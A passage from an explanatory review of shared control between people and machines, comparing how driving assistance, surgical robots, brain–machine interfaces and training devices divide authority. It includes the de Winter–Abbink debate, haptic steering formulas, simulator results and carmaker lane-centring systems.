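# Shared control in driving, robotic surgery, brain–machine interfaces and learning: how each field divides authority between person and machine

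## Shared control and the four fields compared

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time, and their inputs combine into one action. Engineers use it where a machine can help with a task but cannot yet do all of it reliably. The idea comes from research on remotely operated robots in the 1960s and 1970s. It has since developed differently in driving, robot-assisted surgery, brain–machine interfaces (systems that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device) and the training of movement skills.

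In a car with lane-keeping assistance, the driver holds the steering wheel while a motor turns it back towards the middle of the lane. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022), a survey of 55 shared control systems, describes the driver and the motor as moving the wheel at the same time. A driver who wants to steer differently can resist the motor.

Surgeons who fit an artificial joint have to cut the bone to the shape of the implant. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes a robotic arm for this work, the RIO system made by MAKO Surgical. The surgeon moves the arm by hand and feels no resistance as long as the cutter stays inside the planned region, but the arm pushes back when the cutter reaches the edge of that region.

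A person with paralysis may steer a robot arm by brain signals alone. These signals can move the hand roughly towards a cup but are too noisy to guide it over the last few centimetres, so sensors and software line up the grasp. An early version from 2006 used sensor readings to steady reaching and grasping, and its designers called the control shared because it "always reflects input of both brain and sensor".

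The last case is a training device. A learner tracks a moving target with a joystick, and a motor inside the joystick nudges the hand towards the correct path. The help is meant to be temporary, since the learner will eventually have to do the task without it.

The cases differ in authority, meaning how far the person or the machine can determine the final action, especially when their inputs conflict. The driver can overpower the steering motor, whereas the robot limits what the surgeon can do. The user of the brain-controlled arm chooses the cup but leaves the angle of the fingers to the software, and the learner mostly yields to the machine.

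### Manual, traded, supervisory and shared control

The basic vocabulary dates from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated machines for underwater work. Fully autonomous undersea robots were out of reach at the time, so the practical question was how a person and a computer should divide the work. They share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

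In manual control, the person does everything. In supervisory control, which Ferrell and Sheridan introduced in 1967, the person sets intermediate goals, watches the machine carry them out, and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) class supervisory control as a special form of traded control, because the supervisor who steps in takes the task over from the machine.

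Surgeons have used both supervisory and shared control to cut bone. With ROBODOC, an older supervisory system, the surgeon chooses the implant and its placement from scans before the operation. The robot then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches and can abort. With the RIO arm, the surgeon's hand guides the cutter throughout, and the robot resists only at the boundary.

A single vehicle can combine shared and traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of a driver who uses force guidance on the steering wheel together with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. The driver then shares control of steering with the machine and trades control of speed. Control can also be traded without the driver's consent, as when automatic emergency braking takes over because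 there is too little time to ask.

### The 2018 definition and its axioms

Use of the term "shared control" has grown much faster than agreement on its meaning. Abbink and colleagues, whose backgrounds cover all four fields, found 348 publications containing the term in the IEEE's engineering database for 1966 to 1999, and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. Many of the studies they read did not define it. They define it as a human and a robot "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" to perform a changing task that each could manage alone "under ideal circumstances". "Congruently" means, above all, that both parties sense the situation, act on it and sense the result at the same time.

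This rules out many systems that are called shared control. A buzzer that sounds when a car leaves its lane only informs the driver, who still has to decide and act alone. Decision support systems that recommend a course of action are excluded for the same reason. Traded control is excluded because the two parties take turns. Stability control is also excluded. De Winter and colleagues give the example of military aircraft so unstable that only rapid computer corrections keep them flying. The pilot and computer work at the same time, but the pilot could not make those corrections, so the two are not sharing one task.

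That last exclusion is hard to apply consistently. Abbink and colleagues count as shared control an experimental surgical robot that moves its instruments in time with a beating heart, so that the surgeon can operate on what appears to be a still image. A surgeon probably could not follow the heartbeat by hand with the same precision, so the argument against stability control would seem to apply here too. They also include exoskeletons, robotic prostheses and intelligent wheelchairs, whose users often cannot perform the movement alone at all. These cases fit the definition only if "under ideal circumstances" is read very broadly.

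Other researchers use the term more widely. Cimolino and Graham include Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, in which the car drives and the human supervises. De Winter and colleagues object to this kind of usage, saying that even human factors experts apply the phrase to almost any imperfect automation that still needs a person. In robotics, the related term "shared autonomy" is used even more broadly. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, treat it as the newer name for shared control and include schemes that switch authority between the parties at set points, which Sheridan and Verplank would have called trading. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses a still broader sense, in which the operator and autonomous controller work towards a shared goal and the operator may concentrate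 on high-level decisions while software handles obstacles and formation.

Flemisch and colleagues take a middle position, which they illustrate with two people carrying a table. If a simple wagon replaces one person, it helps with the load but controls nothing. If the wagon can sense obstacles and steer around them, control is shared. A bystander who calls out "turn around" influences the outcome without touching the table. Flemisch and colleagues would want anyone who calls this shared control to say that they are extending the term.

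The dispute affects how to read experiments, because a finding about handing over control can easily be mistaken for one about sharing it. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compares the two in a user study with a simulated telepresence robot (a mobile robot through which a distant person sees and moves around). In one condition, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and took over. In the other, the operator's joystick modified the robot's path. The two conditions produced similar outcomes.

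Alongside the definition, Abbink and colleagues set out three axioms for designing and testing such systems. First, the person and the machine should each perceive directly how the other is changing their intended action, before the vehicle or tool responds. A driver, for example, feels a push on the wheel before the car changes course. Second, designers should keep conflicts rare by modelling the machine's behaviour on human behaviour. Third, when a conflict does arise, the person should have enough time and ability to influence the result. A brain-controlled wheelchair, for instance, should signal a turn early enough for its user to overrule it.

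According to the second axiom, sharing control improves safety most where conditions can quickly move outside those the machine was designed for. Adaptive cruise control works well on a straight, dry motorway, but bad weather degrades its tracking and a sharp bend can make it lose the car ahead. On this view, a person who is already taking part can adapt faster than one who has been looking elsewhere. Abbink and colleagues concede that if a system can recognise every such moment accurately and warn in good time, traded control may be the better choice because it frees the person's attention. The axiom also covers performance, which sharing improves most where human skill or perception is the main limitation and the machine compensates for it.

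The third axiom is that tests must cover situations beyond the design limits as well as within them, because the value of keeping a person involved only shows when the machine can't handle the situation. Abbink and colleagues include themselves among those who had not tested this way. They call the usual approach "rather self-confirming", since researchers tested each system on the task it was built for, and they say solid evidence for shared control's advantage over traded control was lacking. The second axiom is therefore a hypothesis, and the third describes how to test it.

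### Levels of a task and ways of combining inputs

Whether control is shared also depends on the part of the task being considered. Abbink and colleagues divide tasks into four levels, using driving as their worked example.

At the strategic level, the driver turns a destination into a route, a series of manoeuvres such as merging at the next junction. At the tactical level, the driver carries out one of these manoeuvres by checking that the neighbouring lane is empty, matching its speed and deciding when to go. The operational level is continuous control, such as holding a distance, staying in the lane or braking at a certain rate. The driver's nerves and muscles, or the car's electrical signals and motors, handle execution. The output of each level becomes the goal of the level below, and sensory information travels back up to show whether the goal was met.

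Person and machine can share control, trade it or work alone at each of these levels independently. Lane-keeping assistance shares control at the operational level and leaves the route entirely to the driver. The brain-controlled wheelchair shares control of tactical decisions, such as whether to turn at the next opening, and handles the fine steering itself. Force feedback can also guide decisions at the higher levels. Abbink and colleagues imagine an indicator stalk that stiffens when a lane change would be unwise, so that the driver feels the advice when starting to signal.

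Designers have three main ways of combining the person's and the machine's inputs into one action. In haptic shared control, which works through touch and force, person and machine both push on the same control, and its resulting position steers the device. The person feels what the machine is doing and can yield or resist, and the outcome depends on how hard each pushes.

In input mixing, also called blending, software combines the person's command with one computed by the machine, often as a weighted average, and sends the result to the device. This requires no physical contact between person and machine. In a car, however, the road wheels may no longer follow the steering wheel in a fixed way, and the driver cannot tell what the machine has added unless the designer provides some other feedback. Abbink and colleagues argue that input mixing in effect gives the machine final authority over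 steering.

An active constraint, or virtual fixture, is a boundary or guide that exists only in software. One kind keeps a tool out of a forbidden region, such as the tissue beyond a planned cut, and another guides it along a desired path. Surgeons usually feel a constraint as a force on the hand, so it overlaps with haptic shared control. The two differ in when the machine acts, since a lane-keeping motor may push gently for much of a journey, while a forbidden-region constraint does nothing until the tool reaches the edge.

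### Two senses of learning

The word "learning" has two meanings in this literature. In one, the person learns. A machine guides a trainee pilot, a surgical novice or a stroke patient, and the aim is a skill that lasts after the guidance stops. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) uses shared autonomy in this way, and also to estimate which parts of a task a learner would gain most from practising.

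In the other sense, the machine learns how to assist. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes an earlier system whose developers trained an assistive policy (the rule that determines what help to give) on simulated movements, then refined it through use by real people. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, to replan a robot's path based on the operator's predicted intention. Its user study compared the learned policy with a hand-written one and with direct control as participants operated a small wheeled robot in a search-and-rescue task.

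Success means different things for training devices and assistive policies. A training device succeeds when the learner no longer needs it, while assistance can succeed without improving the person's own skill, as long as the person and the machine perform well together.

### The four fields side by side

| Field | Who the user is | What the user cannot do well alone | Channel between person and machine | Time available to react | Usual division of authority |
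|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Members of the public, with widely varying skill | Stay attentive and precise over long periods | Steering wheel and pedals, which carry force both ways | Seconds or less | The driver can override; the machine nudges, warns or takes over in an emergency |
| Surgery | Highly trained specialists | Work at very small scale, beside delicate tissue, exactly to a plan | A tool that surgeon and robot both hold, or a remote console | The surgeon mostly sets the pace, but conditions can change suddenly | The surgeon moves the tool; the robot limits where it can go |
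| Brain–machine interfaces | People with severe motor impairments | Move a limb or device, or send precise commands to one | Brain signals in one direction; sight, sound or vibration in the other | Too short for slow brain commands when something sudden happens | The person chooses the goal; the machine works out the movement and guards safety |
| Learning | Novices, or patients relearning a movement | Perform the skill yet | Forces on a joystick, handle or wheel, often with a display | The learner can usually try again | The machine guides at first and should later withdraw |

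Regulations now set part of the division of authority in driving. The 2008 text of UN Regulation No 79, published on EUR-Lex, lets the driver override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. A later amendment from UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, limits the force needed to override an emergency steering function to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Newer rules lean towards having the driver supervise the steering rather than share it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, and in January 2026 UN delegates endorsed standards that let a car begin overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to the European Transport Safety Council's report *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the driver's hands may be off the wheel during this manoeuvre on motorways.

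Surgeons have little patience for equipment that gets in their way, yet they accept a robotic arm that blocks their hand. Part of the reason may be that the boundary it enforces comes from the surgical plan. A limit set before the operation is easier to accept than a judgement the machine makes during it, though it helps only as long as the plan still fits the patient.

The choice of method for brain–machine interfaces depends heavily on the channel between user and device. A steering wheel carries force in both directions at once, so the first axiom is fairly easy to satisfy in a car. Brain signals, which most systems record through electrodes on the scalp, are slow and unreliable, and the user feels no force in return. Abbink and colleagues therefore recommend input mixing for these devices, although they criticise it in cars for giving the machine final authority. They add that users often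 prefer to have authority over the device and should be able to override the assistance except where safety is at stake.

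## Driving: steering together or handing over

Research on automated driving has concentrated on handing over control rather than sharing it. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments that timed drivers as they took control back from an automated car, and another of 189 studies on the warnings that prompt them to do so. They know of only a few experiments that compare shared and traded control directly. Their 2022 article grew out of a debate they had staged for students over ten years. Abbink argues for shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for a middle ground.

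Both debaters would welcome a car that needs no driver. They disagree about the years before such cars are common, when a machine can do much of the driving but a person must do the rest. To keep the debate focused, they limited it to cars and to haptic shared control, in which driver and machine push on the same steering wheel or pedal.

### Six pitfalls of automation

De Winter opens with six ways automation can fall short of its promise. Abbink accepts the list, so they disagree about which design suffers from these problems.

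1. **Loss of awareness.** A person who only watches may miss what is happening on the road, or lose track of which of the car's functions are switched on.
2. **Deskilling.** Manual skill fades when the machine does the work.
3. **Unbalanced workload.** The supervisor has little to do for long periods, then far too much when the machine fails.
4. **Behavioural adaptation.** People use up the added safety margin. When ships got radar, they sailed faster.
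5. **Misuse.** People trust the machine in conditions it cannot handle.
6. **Disuse.** People switch off a system that would have helped them, often because it annoys them or gives false alarms.

The evidence behind the list is uneven. Deskilling is often discussed in the literature, but there is little direct proof of it, because that would take a long study in which one group agreed to give up its automation. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane on target did worse after a break of one or two years, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. Automation can also make some drivers more aware of the road if they have a reason to keep looking, because they no longer have to spend effort on steering.

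### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink argues that the pitfalls come from trading control between driver and car, not from automation itself. A car that drives itself in one part of a city shows that automation can work there, which is far from working everywhere. He points out that an aeroplane took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, yet airliners still carry two pilots.

Pilots can trade control with an autopilot because airlines select and train them, seat them in pairs, and give them checklists and air traffic control. They also usually have time to think. Drivers have none of these advantages, and conditions change faster on the road than in the air, so Abbink expects the same pitfalls of trading control to do more damage in cars.

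In his remedy, a computer that could steer the car alone applies only a limited force to the wheel while the driver keeps hold. A driver who feels each correction should know what the machine is doing, stay in practice and avoid going suddenly from idleness to handling an emergency. Feeling where the guidance goes wrong should also teach the driver how far to trust it. Because the forces vary continuously, the designer has no alarm threshold to set too high or too low, which removes one cause of disuse. Abbink admits that behavioural adaptation persists, but thinks designers can deal with it.

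Abbink defends shared control only for cars whose driver is still responsible for the result. Once manufacturers are willing to take responsibility for what a car does while its automation is on, he considers traded control the best solution.

Much of this was a forecast in 2022, as it had been a decade earlier. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) found plenty of evidence for short-term gains over manual driving. But they conceded that nobody had yet proved continuous forces better than alarms at preserving skill or awareness, or at helping drivers catch the machine's errors.

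### How the forces on the wheel combine

Haptic steering guidance repeats the same steps many times a second. Sensors locate the car in its lane. Software predicts where the car will be a moment later (0.7 seconds in the Delft designs) and calculates the steering wheel angle that would bring it onto the desired path. A motor then applies a torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel in proportion to the difference between that angle and the actual one. The driver also applies a torque, and the steering wheel responds to the sum of the two. The front wheels follow the steering wheel through the ordinary mechanical link.

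In effect, the motor is a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards a moving target. The driver's arms act roughly like a second spring, pulling towards the angle the driver has in mind. Let the driver want the angle θd and the machine θm, and let Kd and Km be the stiffness of the two springs, meaning the torque each produces per degree of difference. With the wheel at angle θ, the driver applies Kd(θd − θ) and the machine applies Km(θm − θ). Leaving aside friction and the tyres' own tendency to straighten the wheel, it comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

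Kd(θd − θ) + Km(θm − θ) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (Kd·θd + Km·θm) / (Kd + Km)

The wheel therefore settles at an average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver wants 10 degrees, the machine computes 4, and the driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.3 newton-metres per degree. As the designer makes the machine stiffer, the wheel settles closer to 4 degrees.

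| Machine stiffness Km (N·m per degree) | Angle at which the wheel settles | Torque each side then applies (N·m) | Torque the driver needs to hold 10 degrees (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5° | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 7.0° | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.5° | 1.35 | 5.4 |

Km sets the machine's authority because it determines how hard the driver must push to override the machine. In every row, the driver can still get the full 10 degrees by pushing harder, as long as the motor stays weaker than human arms. If the designer keeps raising Km without capping the motor's force, the wheel eventually stays at 4 degrees whatever the driver does, so the car is steering itself.

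The driver's stiffness changes too. With the machine at 0.1, a driver who tenses opposing muscles might raise Kd to 0.9, and the wheel would settle at 9.4 degrees. If the driver relaxed to 0.05, it would settle at 6 degrees. Authority can therefore pass back and forth mid-bend without anyone pressing a button, which is the property Abbink values most.

In their 2011 paper, Abbink and colleagues describe the dilemma in choosing Km: a stiff spring is hard to overpower, while a weak one gives little help. They found that none of the user studies with a fixed setting explained how the researchers chose it, and trial and error seemed to be the usual method.

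Software can also vary the wheel's stiffness as the car moves. One Delft system stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of its lane. Another softened the wheel around the angle that led into an obstacle straight ahead, so that the driver could swerve more easily to either side. In the most urgent cases the stiffness could become negative, and the driver had to apply force to keep heading for the obstacle. The driver chose which way to swerve, and the motor helped complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, people using this system reacted at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without guidance and crashed less often.

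Input mixing produces a similar average by other means. It suits steer-by-wire cars, in which a computer reads the steering wheel and sets the angle of the road wheels. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

u = λ·uh + (1 − λ)·uc

Here uh is the driver's command, uc is the computer's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.75, a driver's command of 10 degrees and a computer's command of 4 degrees produce 8.5 degrees, as in the first row of the table. The two formulas are the same if λ equals Kd/(Kd + Km).

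In haptic sharing the driver's muscles help set the weight from moment to moment, whereas in input mixing the software sets it, and at λ = 0 the driver cannot affect the steering by pushing harder. With input mixing, the driver may hold the wheel at 10 degrees while the car steers as if it were at 8.5. If λ changes during the drive, the same movement of the wheel no longer produces the same turn, and Abbink and colleagues warn in a 2018 review that drivers may need a significant period to adapt.

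### The gas pedal and the horse

The Delft group applied the same idea to speed. Its haptic gas pedal takes the sensor information that adaptive cruise control would use and turns it into a force against the driver's foot. The pedal becomes stiffer as the car ahead gets closer. Unlike a steering wheel, a pedal pushes back in only one direction, so a very stiff pedal just prevents the driver from accelerating, whereas a very stiff steering wheel amounts to automatic steering.

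Several tests took place on real roads. *Study on Driver's Car Following Abilities Based on an Active Haptic Support* (Kuge, Yamamura and colleagues, 2006) tested a prototype whose pedal force depended on the gap to the car ahead, measured in seconds, and on the time left before a collision at current speeds. Drivers who naturally followed closely gained the most. They kept a longer and steadier gap, responded faster when it changed and reported less workload. However, the prototype also slowed the car by itself, so the pedal force cannot explain all of these gains. The system in *Development and Evaluation of a Distance Control Assist System* also slowed the car by itself, so the pedal force cannot fully explain why drivers braked less often in a field test. *Design of a Haptic Gas Pedal for Active Car-Following Support* reviewed a wider set of simulator and field tests and found that pedal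 feedback made drivers more vigilant without adding to their workload.

Drivers have not always liked it. De Winter quotes a 1996 study in which they judged the counterforce uncomfortable.

The most relevant test for the debate compared the haptic pedal with adaptive cruise control in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. The cruise control stopped working below 40 miles per hour, so drivers had to switch it back on after each slowdown. They also had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. Abbink and colleagues report that drivers preferred the haptic pedal to both the cruise control and manual driving, mainly because the constant switching irritated them. The test is a rare direct comparison of sharing with trading in real traffic, but its cruise control did not work at speeds common in congestion.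 Later systems can follow the car ahead down to a standstill, which would remove much of the irritation without any sharing.

Supporters of haptic control often compare it to riding a horse. Horse and rider feel each other's intentions through the reins and the saddle, and each learns the other's habits. Researchers working on a flight simulator based two settings on this comparison, called "loose reins" and "tight reins". With loose reins, the machine holds the stick firmly near its chosen position, and the pilot feels what it is doing. The machine holds the stick less firmly with tight reins, so the pilot does most of the flying. If the pilot keeps pushing firmly on the stick in the loose-reins setting, the system switches to tight reins.

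De Winter objects that the comparison with horse riding gives engineers no guidance on how to build anything. He adds that riding takes considerable skill and has one of the worst injury records of any pastime.

### What the simulator studies measured

Abbink's main evidence for ordinary driving is an experiment that Mulder and colleagues published in 2012. In a fixed-base simulator, 42 people of varying age and experience drove around curves with and without haptic guidance. The researchers also let the guidance steer at three strengths with no hands on the wheel. With guidance, drivers reversed the wheel 16% less often than in manual driving, and their largest deviation from the intended path fell by 11%. When the guidance steered alone, the largest deviation fell by 35%.

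Abbink and De Winter can both use these results. Abbink emphasises the gentle setting, at which driver and machine together did better than either did alone. De Winter replies that the strong setting, which a driver could hardly override, kept to the lane better than people did. Shared control outperformed both driver and machine alone only when the machine's influence was weak. That does not refute Abbink, since he wants the machine weak enough to overrule, but it makes accuracy on an easy road a poor argument for sharing control. The experiment also did not test drivers handing control back and forth.

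The two debaters worked together on a second experiment. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, noticed that nearly all earlier studies had fixed the car's speed, which made it impossible to see whether drivers went faster with help. They let 24 drivers choose their own speed on a curved, 13.9-kilometre simulated road. The car was 1.8 metres wide and cones marked a 2.2-metre lane, leaving 20 centimetres on each side. A red dot appeared on the screen whenever a driver hit a cone.

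Every participant drove manually and with three kinds of guidance. One acted on the wheel continuously. Another did the same but faded out between 125 and 130 km/h. The third acted only when the software predicted that the car would stray more than 20 centimetres from the lane centre.

| | Manual | Continuous | Continuous, fading out at high speed | Only when straying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
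| Mean distance from lane centre (m) | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Time off the road (%) | 7.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Self-reported workload (%) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

De Winter cites the first two rows in the debate. Continuous guidance kept drivers an average of 1.3 centimetres closer to the middle of the lane, but they also drove more than 7 km/h faster. Driving faster with guidance is behavioural adaptation, the fourth of the automation pitfalls that the system was meant to avoid.

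The third row is more favourable to Abbink, since time off the road fell by more than half, even at the higher speed. Average distance from the lane centre is a poor guide to the occasional large errors that cause crashes. Guidance that faded out at high speed kept nearly all the benefits without a significant rise in speed, which suggests a remedy for speeding. De Winter replies that a speed limiter would deal with speeding more directly.

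Melman and colleagues designed the task to bring out any adaptation by drivers, with a narrow road and instant feedback on every mistake, so the 7 km/h figure is not a reliable estimate for a family car on a motorway. An earlier comparison of two separate groups of drivers found no significant difference in speed, but it may have been too small to detect one.

### De Winter's case for handing over

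De Winter objects that the gains from shared control are small and that researchers have measured them in lane keeping and car following, where machines already do better than people. If accuracy is the aim, he argues, there is no reason to pass the machine's output through a human arm. Operators of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants have to keep their hands off the controls in certain critical situations because people respond slowly and unreliably.

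De Winter also thinks that shared control brings back several of the problems it is meant to solve. When a driver follows the machine's path closely or holds the wheel lightly, the forces may become too faint for the driver to tell whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, a shared-control system, needs status lights and warnings to keep the driver's hands on the wheel. On deskilling, de Winter points out that physical guidance often fails to help people learn movements, and he calls it speculation to say that sharing control protects skill better than trading it does.

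Lane changes are his clearest example of conflict. If the machine plans to overtake while the driver means to stay in the lane, or the reverse, the two push against each other. Software can predict the driver's intention, but it will sometimes be wrong. Engineers in Delft reduced the conflict, without removing it, by letting the guidance switch to the other lane once the driver pushed hard enough. This felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator made the hill less steep. In a survey of drivers' trust in systems already on the market, lane-keeping assistance scored lower than adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort.

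De Winter and Abbink disagree most sharply about automatic emergency braking. De Winter presents it as traded control that clearly saves lives. Abbink wants it left out of the comparison because it acts only at the last moment, when a human could not react in time, and because nobody drives carelessly expecting it to intervene. De Winter accuses him of protecting his claim by defining it to exclude the counterexample. Abbink is right that emergency braking avoids most of the six pitfalls, since the driver never has to sit and watch. But this shows that those pitfalls come from long supervision followed by a sudden return of control, not from every kind of traded control.

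Abbink and De Winter disagree because they count different cases. Abbink focuses on machine failures, citing a simulator study in which drivers who shared control stayed on the road when the machine failed without warning, while drivers who had handed over control did not. De Winter asks how often such a failure would happen just before a bend, and weighs that risk against the cases in which the machine works and the driver would have made a mistake. He attributes most of the world's 1.35 million annual road deaths to human error, and considers it a moral imperative to delegate driving to machines wherever feasible.

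Petermeijer objects to the use of that statistic. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so a vehicle that works as designed never gets the blame, and "human error" accounts for nearly every crash more or less by definition.

### Time to respond

Abbink and colleagues had already accepted in 2018 that handing over can work when the machine warns the driver early enough. Petermeijer proposes that this depends on the kind of road. On a simple road, such as a motorway in light traffic, good sensors can detect a coming problem in time for the driver to take over. In a more complicated setting, the machine may reach its limits without warning, but under shared control the driver is already steering and can respond at once. In a crowded city centre, Petermeijer expects even shared control to hinder the driver more than it helps, so the driver has to switch it off and steer alone.

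This turns a dispute over principle into something engineers can measure. It is still a hypothesis, as de Winter and colleagues say of the curves they draw to illustrate it. It implies that the better a machine performs in routine conditions, the less its user expects trouble and the worse the outcome when trouble comes. Better technology therefore makes handing over suitable for more roads, but also makes the remaining failures harder to catch.

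Petermeijer also faults Abbink for assuming that drivers who are steering are paying attention. After months with a haptic system, a driver might hold the wheel and think about something else. Poor automation is a nuisance in either design, since drivers must repeatedly switch off a system that steers for them or push against one that steers with them. In a test that involved passing a parked car, though, drivers preferred pushing against the system to switching it off.

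### What carmakers sell

Carmakers have adopted both approaches, often without customers noticing. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied four partial automation systems that keep the car centred in its lane at a set speed while the driver remains responsible. They describe steering as cooperative if lane centring stays on while the driver moves the car within the lane. The designs differed as follows at the time of the survey, in 2023 and 2024.

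| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | Allowed on some roads |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | Not allowed in the version surveyed |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Lane centring stops, and can resume once the driver has returned to the middle | Allowed on some roads |
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring stops until the driver switches it on again | Not allowed |

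The table shows that a system that requires the driver to hold the wheel does not necessarily share control of it. Autopilot requires hands on the wheel but stops centring the car when the driver turns it, while BlueCruise lets the driver take both hands off the wheel and yields when the driver steers.

The survey covered 1,260 regular users, about equally divided among the four makes. Most owners in every group believed that their system stayed on when they steered, which was wrong for Tesla and General Motors systems. These answers suggest that switching off creates some confusion about whether driver or machine is steering, although one argument for it is that it prevents such confusion.

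Participants also watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. One showed a pickup towing a trailer and weaving in and out of the next lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would pass it hands-free, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Mueller works. The difference was 40% when the pickup held steady, and there was almost no difference on an empty road. Mueller suggests that people hesitate to intervene when they have to reactivate the system each time.

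These results support Abbink's view that sharing control keeps drivers willing to act, and they come from people who use such cars every week. But the drivers were describing how they imagined they would behave. They also chose their own cars, so Ford and Nissan owners may differ from Tesla and General Motors owners in ways unrelated to steering.

Carmakers have done less well at preventing misuse. In March 2024 the institute published its first ratings of the safeguards in such systems, including attention monitoring. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates 11 of 14 systems poor, the lowest grade. Only Lexus Teammate reached acceptable.

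There is also little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS found that Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often than unequipped cars, but the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

### The 2022 assumptions in 2026

De Winter assumed in 2022 that automation would keep taking over more of the driving, and predicted that more cars would soon drive themselves on motorways and change lanes without the driver's input. The prediction has largely come true, and the UN standards of January 2026 allow for such lane changes. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page describes a system that can drive almost anywhere, making turns, changing lanes and following a route.

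According to the same page, the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. Abbink preferred traded control only if the manufacturer took responsibility, but with this system the driver still has to supervise and is responsible for the result. De Winter predicted the pace of the technology more accurately. But the most capable systems of this kind have left their users in the position that worried Abbink, with less to do and the same duty to step in.

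Eyes-off driving comes closer to meeting Abbink's condition, because the driver may read or work until the car signals them to take over. The example in the 2022 debate was a Mercedes-Benz system that worked on certain European motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and gave ten seconds' notice before handing back control. De Winter cited it as proof of progress, while Petermeijer cited its limits as evidence that trading control works when the road is simple and the warning comes early.

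Emergency functions have moved toward both handing over and steering together. Gear Live (2026) described a Tesla feature, new in September, that steers around an obstacle when braking alone will not prevent a collision. Drivers can cancel it only by turning the wheel hard against it. The machine takes over without the driver's approval, as de Winter would prefer, and the driver's remaining authority depends on arm strength, as in haptic steering with a very high Km.

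In 2022 Abbink described Waymo's driverless taxis as confined to the less congested parts of some large cities, while de Winter took them as a sign of where all driving was going. These taxis have no driver who could lose skill or attention. Comparing their crash record with that of human drivers on the same streets therefore tests de Winter's claim that machines can drive more safely than people, but not Abbink's claim about how a machine should work with a driver who is still present and responsible.

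## Surgery: the surgeon moves and the robot sets limits

In a car with haptic guidance, the machine guides the driver toward a course, and the driver can overpower it. Surgical robots mostly reverse these roles. The surgeon moves the tool and makes the decisions, while the robot filters the surgeon's movements, scales them down, or blocks those that would depart from a plan. The surgeon decides when to cut and how fast, but may be unable to push the tool past a set boundary.

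This division follows from what surgeons and robots each do badly. Abbink and colleagues say that surgeons need help working on structures so small or delicate that they approach the limits of human touch and steadiness. Surgeons also need help combining information from several sources, such as last week's scan and the bone in front of them, while their hands are busy. Robots do both well but cope badly with anything the plan left out, so they get the part of the work that someone can specify in advance.

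Feeling in control also matters less here than with a device that someone wears all day, according to Guptasarma and Kennedy's *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* (2023). They suggest that designers of a tool for a single procedure may be able to put safety and performance first.

### Remote consoles and shared tools

The da Vinci system, made by Intuitive Surgical, is the best-known teleoperated surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the robot reproduces the movements with instruments inside the patient. Because no mechanical link joins the handles to the instruments, software can change the surgeon's movements before the instruments carry them out.

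The robot modifies the surgeon's hand movements in two ways. Motion scaling shrinks them, so at a ratio of five to one, 10 millimetres at the handle become 2 millimetres at the instrument. Tremor filtering suppresses fast movements and lets slow ones through. This works because a hand trembles about ten times a second, much faster than a surgeon makes deliberate movements.

Neither function needs a plan or knowledge of the patient's anatomy. A tremor filter could not perform any part of an operation alone, so it hardly meets the 2018 definition of shared control. Abbink and colleagues classify the experimental robot that follows a beating heart as input mixing, because the surgeon does not feel its corrections.

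In 2018, the da Vinci robot gave surgeons no sense of touch, so they had to judge how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. In *Forbidden region dynamic active constraints for tele-operative surgery*, Cui calls the lack of touch one of the biggest technical limitations of most commercial teleoperated robots, because it adds to the surgeon's mental workload and makes the task less safe. Intuitive's da Vinci 5, which US regulators cleared in 2024, can use instruments that measure force at the tip and pass it back to the surgeon's hands.

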